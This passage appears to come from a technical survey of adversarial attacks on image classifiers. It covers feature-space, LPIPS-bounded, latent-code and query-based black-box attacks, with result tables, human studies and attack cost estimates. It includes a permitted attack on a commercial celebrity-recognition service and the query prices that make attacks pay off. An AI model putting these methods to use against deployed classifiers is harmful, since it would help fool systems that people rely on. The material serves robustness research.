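Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, borrow an idea from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the manner of another. A hidden layer of an image network has many channels, each a grid of activations that records where some pattern occurs. The attack treats a channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ as style, and the arrangement of its high and low values as content. It replaces each activation B with

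B′ = eˢ(B − μ) + eᵐμ

The attacker chooses s and m separately for every channel. When any wrong label counts as success, both must lie between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5, so the mean and the standard deviation can each grow by up to half or shrink by up to a third.

A decoder then turns the altered features into an image. Xu and colleagues train it on pairs of images from the same class, so it learns to combine the content of one with the style of the other. The search rewards a wrong label and penalises any mismatch between the decoded image's features and the intended ones. For ImageNet, the chosen layer has 512 channels, so the search has only 1,024 variables. But every step runs through the decoder, the attacked classifier and the encoder, and one test used 2,000 steps.

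The table shows the accuracy of defended classifiers. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and Pixel-DP adds noise inside the network to obtain a robustness guarantee.

| Data set and defence | No change | Decoded, no attack | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, domain adaptation | 84.84% | 84.81% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
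| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| CIFAR-10, Pixel-DP | 44.3% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

On a defended ImageNet network, accuracy was 12.5% under PGD and 1.25% under the style attack. Decoding alone barely lowers accuracy, so the search causes the errors. However, the style attack far exceeds the pixel limits these defences were built for, as the next table shows.

| Classifier | Change | Pixel ℓ∞ | Pixel ℓ2 | Feature ℓ2 |
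|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | PGD | 0.03 | 1.51 | 41.71 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Decoded, no attack | 0.19 | 1.85 | 25.13 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Style attack | 0.27 | 4.08 | 43.38 |
| ImageNet, defended | PGD | 0.03 | 9.24 | 227 |
| ImageNet, defended | Decoded, no attack | 0.88 | 44.67 | 214 |
| ImageNet, defended | Style attack | 0.86 | 54.89 | 236 |

On ImageNet, the style attack's pixel perturbation is six times as long as PGD's, and decoding without any attack already produces a perturbation four-fifths as long. Xu and colleagues stress that the feature distances are similar for the two attacks. But before measuring these distances, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The altered channel has mean eᵐμ and standard deviation eˢσ, so

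(B′ − eᵐμ) / (eˢσ) = (B − μ) / σ

If the decoder reproduced the altered features exactly, the distance would be zero no matter how much the style had changed. The distances therefore measure how well the content survived and exclude the change the attacker made on purpose.

Human judgement is better evidence. In one study, 110 participants saw an original image and its altered version for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose the altered image 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. In a direct comparison on a defended ImageNet network, people preferred PGD's images to the style attack's by 60% to 40%, but the style attack succeeded 88% of the time and PGD only 58%.

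Defenses against pixel changes gave little protection against feature changes, and vice versa. Roth and colleagues' detector, which uses last-layer features, caught 99.61% of PGD's images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.04% of the style attack's. PGD training reduced PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 44.2%, but it reduced the style attack's only from 100% to 94.0%. Training on style attacks reduced their success rate to 73.3% and left PGD's at 92.7%.

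### Limiting the change in content

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) presents D2B, an attack that limits the change in individual activations, which carry an image's content. D2B changes pixels directly, so it needs no decoder.

A single numerical limit for all activations works badly. Raising an activation from 0 to 1 may mean that a pattern has appeared, while raising it from 15 to 16 may mean almost nothing. D2B therefore limits how far each activation moves within its own usual range. Let Cᵢ(y) be the share of training images on which neuron i has an activation of y or less. The limit is then

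|Cᵢ(yᵢ′) − Cᵢ(yᵢ)| ≤ ε

For example, suppose that a neuron's activations follow a standard bell curve and ε is 0.1. An activation of 0 can fall by only 0.25, because many images have values near 0. An activation of 2, which is rare, can fall by 0.84.

The attack limits the change in activations with a penalty that rises steeply as the change nears the maximum allowed. It measures activations before a ReLU, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and would erase any changes among them. The activations usually come from a separate reference network, so each step runs two networks, while an ordinary pixel attack runs one.

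Xu and colleagues compared D2B with seven other attacks:

- BIM, which is PGD without a random start;
- their own style attack;
- a "semantic" attack on colour and texture;
- a spatial attack that moves pixels;
- a sparse attack that avoids large changes to conspicuous pixels;
- a "hot-cold" attack limited by SSIM;
- the Latent Attack of Kumari and colleagues.

For each of 37 settings, participants saw 100 pairs of images for five seconds each and picked the one that looked unreal. There were 252 participants in all.

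Against an adversarially trained ResNet-152, one setting of D2B removed the correct label from the network's top five guesses for 97% of images, and people took the altered image for the real one 36% of the time. Among attacks whose images looked about as natural, BIM with a limit of 2% of the brightness range succeeded only 37% of the time, and one version of the style attack succeeded 66% of the time. The semantic attack always succeeded at one setting, but people took its images for real only 4% of the time.

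On an ordinary ResNet-50, D2B with the same setting did about as well as BIM in both naturalness and the network's confidence in the wrong label, so D2B's advantage over pixel attacks appeared mainly on a network trained to resist them.

The next table compares pixel distances at similar levels of success. Confidence is the chosen wrong label's lead over the next-highest score. The percentages after D2B are its feature limit as a share of the change that BIM caused.

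| Network | Attack | Result | Pixel ℓ2 | Pixel ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BIM | Confidence 81.9 | 10.81 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | D2B, 50% | Confidence 84.5 | 8.25 | 0.11 |
| Defended ResNet-152 | BIM | 58% success | 14.49 | 0.04 |
| Defended ResNet-152 | D2B, 10% | 61% success | 6.65 | 0.11 |

On the defended network, D2B's perturbation is less than half as long as BIM's in ℓ2, although its largest change to one channel is nearly three times as big. This is weak evidence that limiting feature change is a good way to find short pixel perturbations, because BIM limits only the largest change and does not minimize ℓ2 length. In a 224-by-224 image, changing every channel by 0.04 gives a length of 15.5, so BIM's perturbation was nearly as long as its limit allowed. A minimum-norm ℓ2 attack, such as Carlini–Wagner, would be a fairer comparison. Both BIM and D2B also ran until confidence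 stopped rising, so neither searched for the smallest change that works.

### Limiting LPIPS

The attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues limit LPIPS, which combines several layers into one distance. At each position in a layer, they scale the list of channel activations to length 1. They then divide by the square root of the number of positions and join all the layers into one vector φ(x). The problem is to

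maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Under this limit, the best small step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇ₓL, where J is the Jacobian of φ. For the two-pixel classifier solved earlier, this is the direction of the best feature step converted back to pixels. Inverting JᵀJ takes too much computation for a real network, so Perceptual PGD, the paper's first attack, approximates this step. The approximation takes five rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass. The attack then has to bring the image back within the limit.

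The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) avoids the inversion. It subtracts from the loss a penalty equal to λ times the amount by which the LPIPS distance exceeds ε, and repeats the search with up to five values of λ. The table gives passes per image, calculated from Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas, assuming that AlexNet computes LPIPS and that three rounds are enough to bring the distance back within the limit.

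| Attack | Steps | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Perceptual PGD | 40 | 520 | 520 |
| LPA | 5 × 40 | 605 | 405 |

Both perceptual attacks take about 13 times as many passes as PGD with 40 steps. The difference in computation is smaller, because most of the additional passes run through AlexNet, which takes much less computation than the ResNet-50 under attack. LPA runs the ResNet-50 forward and backward 200 times, as often as PGD with 200 steps. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that measures LPIPS with the classifier's features. Its ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD.

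To test how visible the changes were, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table lists settings with roughly similar visibility, and each success rate is for a classifier trained against that type of attack.

| Attack | Limit | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
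| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| ℓ2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Spatial | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |

Perceptual PGD was less visible and more successful than either pixel attack. This may be partly because the classifiers' training protects them less well against LPIPS attacks than against pixel attacks.

Across all attacks and limits, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a change, and even LPIPS computed with an untrained network did better than ℓ2. But LPIPS is less reliable once an attacker optimises against it. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of Perceptual PGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. Perceptual PGD may have used less of its limit, but the limit alone does not determine how visible a change is.

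Training on LPIPS attacks protected against a wider range of changes than training on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best LPIPS-trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five of the other attack types tested, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. Under the ℓ∞ attack alone, however, it was less accurate than the network trained against that attack (45.0% versus 55.7%).

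### The smallest change to a latent code

Distance between latent codes is another alternative to a pixel norm. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) searched for the smallest code change that would alter a classifier's label. It tested five classifiers on each of three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, labelling faces as female or male, and telling bedrooms from churches. Two of the five had ordinary training, one of them for a single pass through the data. The others trained on images with routine variations, on images with visible random noise, or on both. Training with noise also makes a classifier more resistant to adversarial pixel changes, and it is faster than PGD training.

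Each class had its own generator. The search started by shrinking an image's code by 29%, which moved it towards an average member of its class, and then ran PGD on the code. Without enough shrinking, the search tended to produce codes with unusually large norms, which the generator handled badly. When the code shrank by only 11%, about half of the altered faces had visible flaws.

The table gives the average size of the smallest perturbation in pixels and in codes. Each size is the perturbation's ℓ2 length divided by the square root of its number of entries.

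| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | One pass | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 |
| Faces | Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 |
| Faces | Varied images | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 |
| Faces | Noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 |
| Faces | Both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 |
| Scenes | One pass | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0682 |
| Scenes | Several passes | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.0952 |
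| Scenes | Varied images | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.0947 |
| Scenes | Noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0841 |
| Scenes | Both | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.0904 |

For faces, the classifier trained on noise withstood pixel perturbations 3.5 times as large as the one given several passes of ordinary training did, but its latent distance was 8% shorter. The correlation between latent distance and clean accuracy, calculated from the table, is 0.99 for faces and 0.71 for scenes. The correlation between latent distance and pixel distance is −0.34 for faces and 0.16 for scenes. Five small classifiers per task are too few for the exact values to be reliable, but there is no sign here that pixel robustness brings latent robustness.

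Latent and pixel robustness rose together only on digits. That result may reflect the generators' faults, because the search had to move the latent codes so far that it reached regions where the generators had no training. On the other two tasks, fooling the noise-trained classifiers did not require larger changes to the codes, but the changes that fooled them altered the image more, both in pixels and to the eye.

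Stutz and colleagues found a similar result in a more controlled experiment. They trained the same network architecture on different numbers of images, from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, attacks on the codes succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. The link between test error and the success of attacks on the codes was clear for synthetic letters and handwritten characters, and weaker for pictures of clothing.

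They argue that ordinary adversarial examples leave the image manifold, the set of images that the data source could produce. Such images rarely occur in normal use, so test accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles them. An altered image that stays on the manifold could occur in normal use, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error that the attacker found by searching. Consistent with this, training on altered images that stay on the manifold reduced test error, especially when there were few training images and the generator was accurate. Attacks limited by latent distance therefore test a different weakness from attacks limited by pixel distance, and a classifier's robustness to one is a poor guide to its robustness to the other.

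### Whether the true label has changed

Large semantic changes raise an objection that small pixel limits mostly avoid. If an attack turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, a classifier that answers "6" is correct, but the success rate counts its answer as an error. Stutz and colleagues therefore accept an altered image x′ as adversarial only if its original label y is still the most probable one:

p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

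They object to a well-known theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the attacker in that argument may change the true label.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so each study relied on a substitute. The labels are most reliable for the synthetic letters used by Stutz and colleagues, because the letter is a separate input to the true generator and the attack could change only the position, size, slant and rotation. For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, as did Buzhinsky and colleagues. A generator trained only on fives should produce only fives, but an imperfect one may not. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their altered faces were not very realistic. The labels are also doubtful for the digits of Buzhinsky and colleagues, because the codes were outside the generators' usual range.

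Laidlaw and colleagues have a more direct check of whether an attacked image still shows the same thing as the original. Participants could not distinguish the two images in 86% of LPA's pairs at an LPIPS limit of 0.25, so the attack cannot have changed what those images show. The other pairs looked different to participants, but a visible difference is usually far too small to turn one object into another.

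The check is weaker for the style attack and D2B. The style attack preserves the arrangement of features and trains its decoder on pairs from one class, and D2B limits each activation. Both user studies asked which image looked real, and a convincing photograph of a different object could pass that test. Asking people to name the object in each altered image, shown by itself, would test the label directly.

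### Choosing a measure of size

Anyone can compute pixel norms from two images without choosing a network, and verifiers can prove guarantees about them. They work well for comparing attacks that make the same kind of change, but badly for comparing attacks that make different kinds. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured five types of attack, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances varied enormously, while LPIPS gave similar distances to changes that were about equally visible.

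A feature measure depends on the network, layers and scaling used, and it is weak evidence when an attack is designed to keep it small. D2B's changes in activation are much smaller than BIM's, but only D2B limits them. A fairer comparison would use a measure that neither attack limits.

Removing the limit altogether does not solve the problem. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) trained a generator with a penalty on pixel differences but no fixed limit, and reported 90.83% success on handwritten digits at a PSNR of 21.7 decibels. However, it trained the classifier at the same time to mislabel the generated images, so the classifier's errors do not show that the generator could fool an existing classifier.

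Human ratings are the most direct evidence of whether a change is visible, but they depend on what people are asked. Asking whether two images differ is a stricter test than asking which one looks real. The style attack's 41.9% and the Latent Transfer Attack's 19.0% also come from different questions, so ranking the two attacks would require showing both sets of images to the same people under the same conditions.

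## Searching without gradients, in pixels and in compressed codes

Nearly every attack described so far computes gradients on a model the attacker can inspect. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient or search without one, and every attempt uses a query. Compressed codes should help most in this setting, because a query returns the loss at only one point, while a backward pass gives every derivative at once.

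### Estimating a gradient from queries

Let f(x) be the loss the attacker wants to lower, computed from the scores that the model returns. The simplest estimate changes one channel value at a time. If eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small number, then

derivative for channel value i ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates gradients using two queries per channel value. The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 channel values, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead updates 128 values per step, which takes 256 queries.

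Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, change all the values together, along a random direction u of length 1:

g = b · (f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β · u

The fraction measures how fast the loss rises along u, β is a small distance, and b sets the scale. An estimate from one direction takes two queries. Averaging over q directions takes q + 1 queries, because f(x) is the same for all of them and needs only one query.

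In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.002 for this image. A single estimate is therefore mostly noise, but many estimates averaged together point along the gradient. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's squared error that is about four times the gradient's squared length for small q and the best choice of b. Guessing zero would give a squared error equal to the gradient's squared length, so the bound does not guarantee that a single estimate is better than guessing zero. The search makes progress because the estimates' small components along the gradient add up over many steps, while the noise largely cancels.

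Natural evolution strategies (NES) make a similar estimate by drawing several random changes from a bell curve and weighting each by the resulting loss.

### The number of dimensions

For searches of this kind, the standard bound on the remaining error after T steps is proportional to √(d/T). AutoZOOM's ImageNet code has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so

268,203 / 3,072 ≈ 87 and √87 ≈ 9.3

After the same number of steps, the bound is 9.3 times lower for the search over compressed codes than for the search over pixels. The search over codes needs 87 times fewer steps to reach the same bound.

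This upper limit on the error doesn't predict how many queries an attack needs. It leaves out constants such as the smoothness of the loss, which the decoder changes. An attack can also stop as soon as the label changes, long before the search converges. The error is measured relative to the best point in the space searched, and the best point in the code space may be worse than the best point in the full image space.

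Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM with and without its compressed code. The table compares the measured reduction in queries with the reduction expected if the number of queries were proportional to the number of dimensions.

| Data set | Dimensions, image and code | Saving if proportional | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 and 196 | 75% | 35–40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 and 192 | 94% | 35–40% |
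| ImageNet | 268,203 and 3,072 | 99% | at least 95% |

The ImageNet figure is a minimum because the search in full pixel space had not succeeded after 200,000 queries.

Having fewer dimensions is not enough by itself. Suppose that a decoder confines the perturbation to k of the d dimensions without stretching it, and that these k dimensions contain a share ρ of the gradient's squared length. The average squared slope along a random direction is then ‖∇f‖²/d in the full space and ρ‖∇f‖²/k in the smaller one, an improvement by a factor of

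ρd / k

If the k dimensions are random, ρ averages k/d and the factor is 1, so the attacker gains nothing. The ImageNet code gives no advantage if it contains 1.15% of the gradient's squared length, and increases the squared slope 44-fold if it contains half. A useful decoder therefore has to produce patterns to which the classifier is unusually sensitive.

A search space that is too small can also exclude the perturbations that work. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) search for a small tile and repeat it across the image. They note that a smaller tile makes the search easier but can lower the success rate, because it forces a rigid pattern on the perturbation.

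### AutoZOOM's query counts

AutoZOOM adds the decoder's output to the original photograph:

x′ = x + D(δ′)

The decoder D produces only the perturbation, so the photograph never passes through D and has no reconstruction error. D can be the second half of a trained autoencoder or bilinear resizing, a fixed rule that enlarges a small image smoothly. The attack uses one random direction per step until it finds an adversarial example, then averages over several directions per step to shrink the perturbation.

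The table shows results for 50 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. Distortion is the average ℓ2 distortion per pixel at the first success, in units of 10⁻⁵. The last column gives the number of queries needed to reduce distortion to 20 units.

| Attack and decoder | Success | Queries to first success | Distortion | Queries to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
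| ZOO, resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.25 | 2,296,294 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 | 1,613,078 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 | 15,064 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 | 14,915 |

AutoZOOM needs over 99% fewer queries than ZOO because it estimates the gradient along random directions instead of one value at a time. All four attacks search the same reduced space, so this result doesn't show how searching that space compares with searching full pixel space. The only such comparison is in the previous table, which covers queries but not distortion.

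AutoZOOM's distortion at first success is about three times ZOO's. If distortion is measured as squared length, as the loss function suggests, AutoZOOM's perturbations are 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as ZOO's. ZOO's average also excludes the quarter of images on which it failed, which were probably the hardest.

The larger perturbations result partly from stopping early. In a test where any wrong label counted as success, Tu and colleagues set a stricter distortion limit of 5 units. AutoZOOM with resizing needed 4,639 queries on average to meet it, and ZOO needed 334,902. Both met it in more than 90% of their successful attacks.

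### A learned decoder against plain resizing

ZOO's two rows differ only in the decoder, so comparing them shows the autoencoder's effect. The autoencoder reduced queries by 29% and raised success by 16 percentage points, but distortion was four times as high. Some of that increase may come from harder images that only the autoencoder version attacked successfully.

At equal distortion and with the best tested settings for each decoder, AutoZOOM's autoencoder used 15% fewer queries than resizing on digits, 59% fewer on CIFAR-10 and 1% fewer on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues recommend resizing as the practical choice because it needs no training.

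The tests also favoured the autoencoder. For ImageNet, Tu and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 photographs from the ten classes they attacked. For CIFAR-10, they trained it on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images and attacked images from the other 100.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) found less benefit from the autoencoder in *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack*. They ran both versions to the end of the shrinking stage, again counting any wrong label as success. The autoencoder version needed 12% more queries than the resizing version on digits and 12% fewer on CIFAR-10, and its perturbations were 30% and 21% longer, respectively. Most of AutoZOOM's benefit from a smaller space seems to come from coarse, smooth perturbations, which an attacker can produce without a trained network.

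### Fewer queries and perturbation size

Bai and colleagues' own method, NP-Attack, is stronger evidence for using a learned decoder. It uses a neural process, a network that reconstructs an image by predicting each channel value from its position and a code. The attack changes the code, decodes it, and brings the result back within a pixel limit. The table shows their results for 100 ImageNet photographs, where any wrong label counted as success. NES, N-Attack and NP-Attack all had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Bandits adds to NES the assumption that gradients are similar at neighbouring pixels and from one step to the next.

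| Attack | Success | Queries | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | 1.20 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 3,024 | 9.34 |
| NES | 100% | 3,985 | 17.72 |
| N-Attack | 100% | 2,075 | 24.01 |
| Bandits | 100% | 1,165 | – |
| NP-Attack | 100% | 867 | 10.96 |

NP-Attack's lower query count comes with perturbations nine times as long as ZOO's, but shorter than those of NES and N-Attack, which search pixels. Changing every channel by the limit of 0.05 would give a length of 25.9. N-Attack's perturbations are almost that long, and NP-Attack's are less than half that length. ZOO's perturbations are short because it uses many more queries to shrink them.

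NP-Attack's results also contradict the simple argument that searching fewer dimensions takes fewer queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, one version searches 128 numbers for each of the 3,072 channel values, or 393,216 in all, and another searches 128 numbers shared by the whole image. The first needed 94 queries and the second 144, compared with 183 for N-Attack, which searches in pixels. The decoder apparently helps by turning random changes into patterns that follow the picture, rather than by making the code small.

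### Searching with only the predicted label

Some services return only a label. A small change to the image then usually produces no visible response, so the attacker has to work at the boundary, where small changes do alter the label. HopSkipJump (HSJA) starts from an image that already has the desired label and moves it towards the source image, the one the attacker wants it to resemble:

1. Find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the current image and the source.
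2. Submit many slightly altered copies of that point, and use their labels to estimate which direction leads back into the desired class.
3. Step in that direction, then return to step 1.

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, run this procedure on the codes of StyleGAN2, a face generator. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, encodes both photographs as codes of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers and minimises

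‖w′ − w‖ subject to the decoded image G(w′) having the desired label

where w is the source's code. The search starts with the desired label and never gives it up, so success is 100% by construction, and there is no number of queries to first success. The useful measure is how close the image gets to the source for a given number of queries.

The table shows averages for two ResNet-18 classifiers, one that labels faces as female or male and one that recognises 307 people. A closer match has lower LPIPS and higher face similarity, which is computed with a face-recognition network.

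| Queries | Female or male, LPIPS: pixels | Codes | Identity, LPIPS: pixels | Codes | Identity, face similarity: pixels | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.484 | 0.066 | 0.313 | 0.164 | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| 1,000 | 0.340 | 0.052 | 0.287 | 0.119 | 0.569 | 0.719 |
| 5,000 | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.061 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.821 | 0.811 |
| 20,000 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

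At first, searching over compressed codes works far better than searching over pixels. On the female-or-male task, 500 queries in codes give about the same LPIPS distance as 10,000 in pixels. But the code search soon stops improving much, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search has caught up on LPIPS. For identity, the pixel search is clearly ahead on both measures by then. Na and colleagues suggest starting the search in codes and finishing it in pixels.

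These figures make the codes look better than they are because they leave out reconstruction error in two ways. Na and colleagues measured distance from the decoded source, G(w), instead of the original photograph, and they used only photographs whose label stayed the same after encoding and decoding. They add that the altered face sometimes looked wrong even when the two codes were very close.

With Clarifai's permission, they also attacked its celebrity-recognition service, which distinguishes more than 10,000 people. Over five runs of about 20,000 queries, the average LPIPS distance was 0.125 and the average face similarity was 0.694. Both were worse than the results on their own classifier after 5,000 queries.

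*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) found that when the generator is a diffusion model, its denoising steps can undo an attack. An attack that adjusted the emerging image with an NES estimate from eight queries per step fooled the target in 10% of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the image back towards its original class. The success rate was 49% when the eight queries per step were used to search the condition, the input that specifies what the generator should draw.

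### Mapping many failures with 650 queries

A developer testing a model may want a varied collection of failures instead of one adversarial example. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, search a generator's codes for images that belong to a chosen source class but the model assigns to a chosen target class. Their method, ATLAS, fits a statistical model that uses the code to predict the target class's lead over its nearest rival. It uses some queries to test codes with a predicted lead near zero, which helps locate the edge of a failure region, and others to test codes it predicts are clear failures, which helps collect examples. A second model learns to correct the first one's errors.

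Each attack could make up to 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of classes. The table gives the median number of queries to first success and, in brackets, the share of pairs on which the attack succeeded. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient entry, and BayesOpt uses a statistical model to look for a single success.

| Classifier | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | BayesOpt | Random codes |
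|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 164 (95%) | 181 (75%) | 60 (100%) | 36 (100%) | 408 (26%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 203 (95%) | 143 (65%) | 72 (100%) | 57 (95%) | 106 (60%) |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 83 (100%) | 121 (95%) | 47 (100%) | 44 (100%) | 96 (85%) |
| ImageNet | 229 (85%) | 97 (90%) | 151 (95%) | 130 (90%) | 107 (60%) |
| ImageNet, defended | 162 (100%) | 98 (85%) | 147 (85%) | 102 (100%) | 25 (55%) |

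The medians cover only successful pairs, so an attack that succeeds only on easy pairs can have a low median. Random codes needed a median of 25 queries on the defended ImageNet model, but failed on nearly half of the pairs.

ATLAS is slower than BayesOpt to find its first adversarial image but finds a more varied set. It collected an average of 72 to 203 adversarial images per pair, fewer than SignHunter's 184 to 307, but SignHunter's codes were tightly clustered. The average distance from a SignHunter code to its nearest neighbor was 24% to 31% of the average distance between any two of its codes, compared with 55% to 65% for ATLAS.

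These images have no perturbation size, because the generator creates them from scratch, but their true labels are uncertain. In the sets aimed at "goldfish", Gibson and colleagues found shapes resembling petals, feathers and parts of birds, so some images may not clearly belong to their source class either. The test compares ways of searching codes with each other, so it gives no evidence that codes are better than pixels.

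### Pixel attacks that need no generator

The best pixel attacks also avoid treating every channel value as independent. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square blocks at random positions and keeps the changes that help. A few numbers describe each change, and the attack does not estimate a gradient. On ImageNet, with any wrong label counting as success, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best ℓ∞ attack, SignHunter. It also beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, partly because defences that distort gradients do not affect it.

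Square Attack keeps its perturbation close to the allowed limit throughout, so it saves queries but doesn't look for the smallest change. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at minimising the perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially in ℓ∞.

A pixel-space attack that only lowers the correct class's score may drift from one wrong class to another. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) prevents this by fixing the leading wrong class as the target early in the search. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 percentage points and reduced the average number of iterations by 43%. It did not help attacks whose loss already compared the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class.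 A better loss can therefore save as many queries as a learned decoder did in some of AutoZOOM's tests.

Label-only pixel attacks have also improved at small query counts, where Latent-HSJA had its advantage. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) first uses edges and local patches to guide changes to the image, and estimates the boundary only once the image is close to the source. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), uses about 15 queries per image to choose a block size for a standard model and 25 for a robust one. It generally succeeds more often than earlier attacks under tight query limits. On ImageNet, it sometimes averages more queries than a weaker attack because its average includes successes on hard images, which the weaker attack's average leaves out.

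The papers that introduced AutoZOOM, NP-Attack, Latent-HSJA and ATLAS did not compare them with Square Attack in pixel space. Their savings are therefore relative to weaker pixel searches, and a comparison with Square Attack using the same number of queries and the same pixel limits could reduce or reverse them.

### The cost of the generator

Query counts also leave out the time it takes to train a decoder. Bai and colleagues needed about 5 hours for digits, 45 for CIFAR-10 and 72 for ImageNet, on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. An attacker trains the decoder once and can then use it to attack any number of similar images.

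Whether training NP-Attack is worthwhile depends on the price of a query. Na and colleagues report that Clarifai charges $0.001. At that price, NP-Attack saves about $0.30 per ImageNet photograph over Bandits when the attack can produce any wrong label. If GPU time costs $1 an hour, training pays for itself after about 240 photographs. When the attack must produce a chosen label, NP-Attack needed 8,001 queries per photograph and Bandits needed 25,341, so training pays for itself after five photographs. If a service limits the number of queries, training could be worthwhile even for one image.

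Latent-HSJA avoids most of the training by using an existing generator and encoder, but the generator has to suit the task. The attacker also needs a starting image with the desired label. Na and colleagues show that random faces can be used, though the attack then needs more queries. A set of 1,000 random faces covered 242 of the 307 identities when the generator was trained on the same collection of faces as the classifier, and 183 when it was trained on a different one.

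Some attacks also require work that their query counts leave out. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) points out that many recent methods save queries by relying on a surrogate model or extra training. DifAttack, for instance, trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images, which the attacker has to make first.

Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons should also include computation during the attack. In Gibson and colleagues' tests, every run of NES and SignHunter took at most two minutes, while the slowest run of ATLAS took 37 minutes. Two BayesOpt runs on ImageNet reached the 12-hour limit before using all 650 queries.
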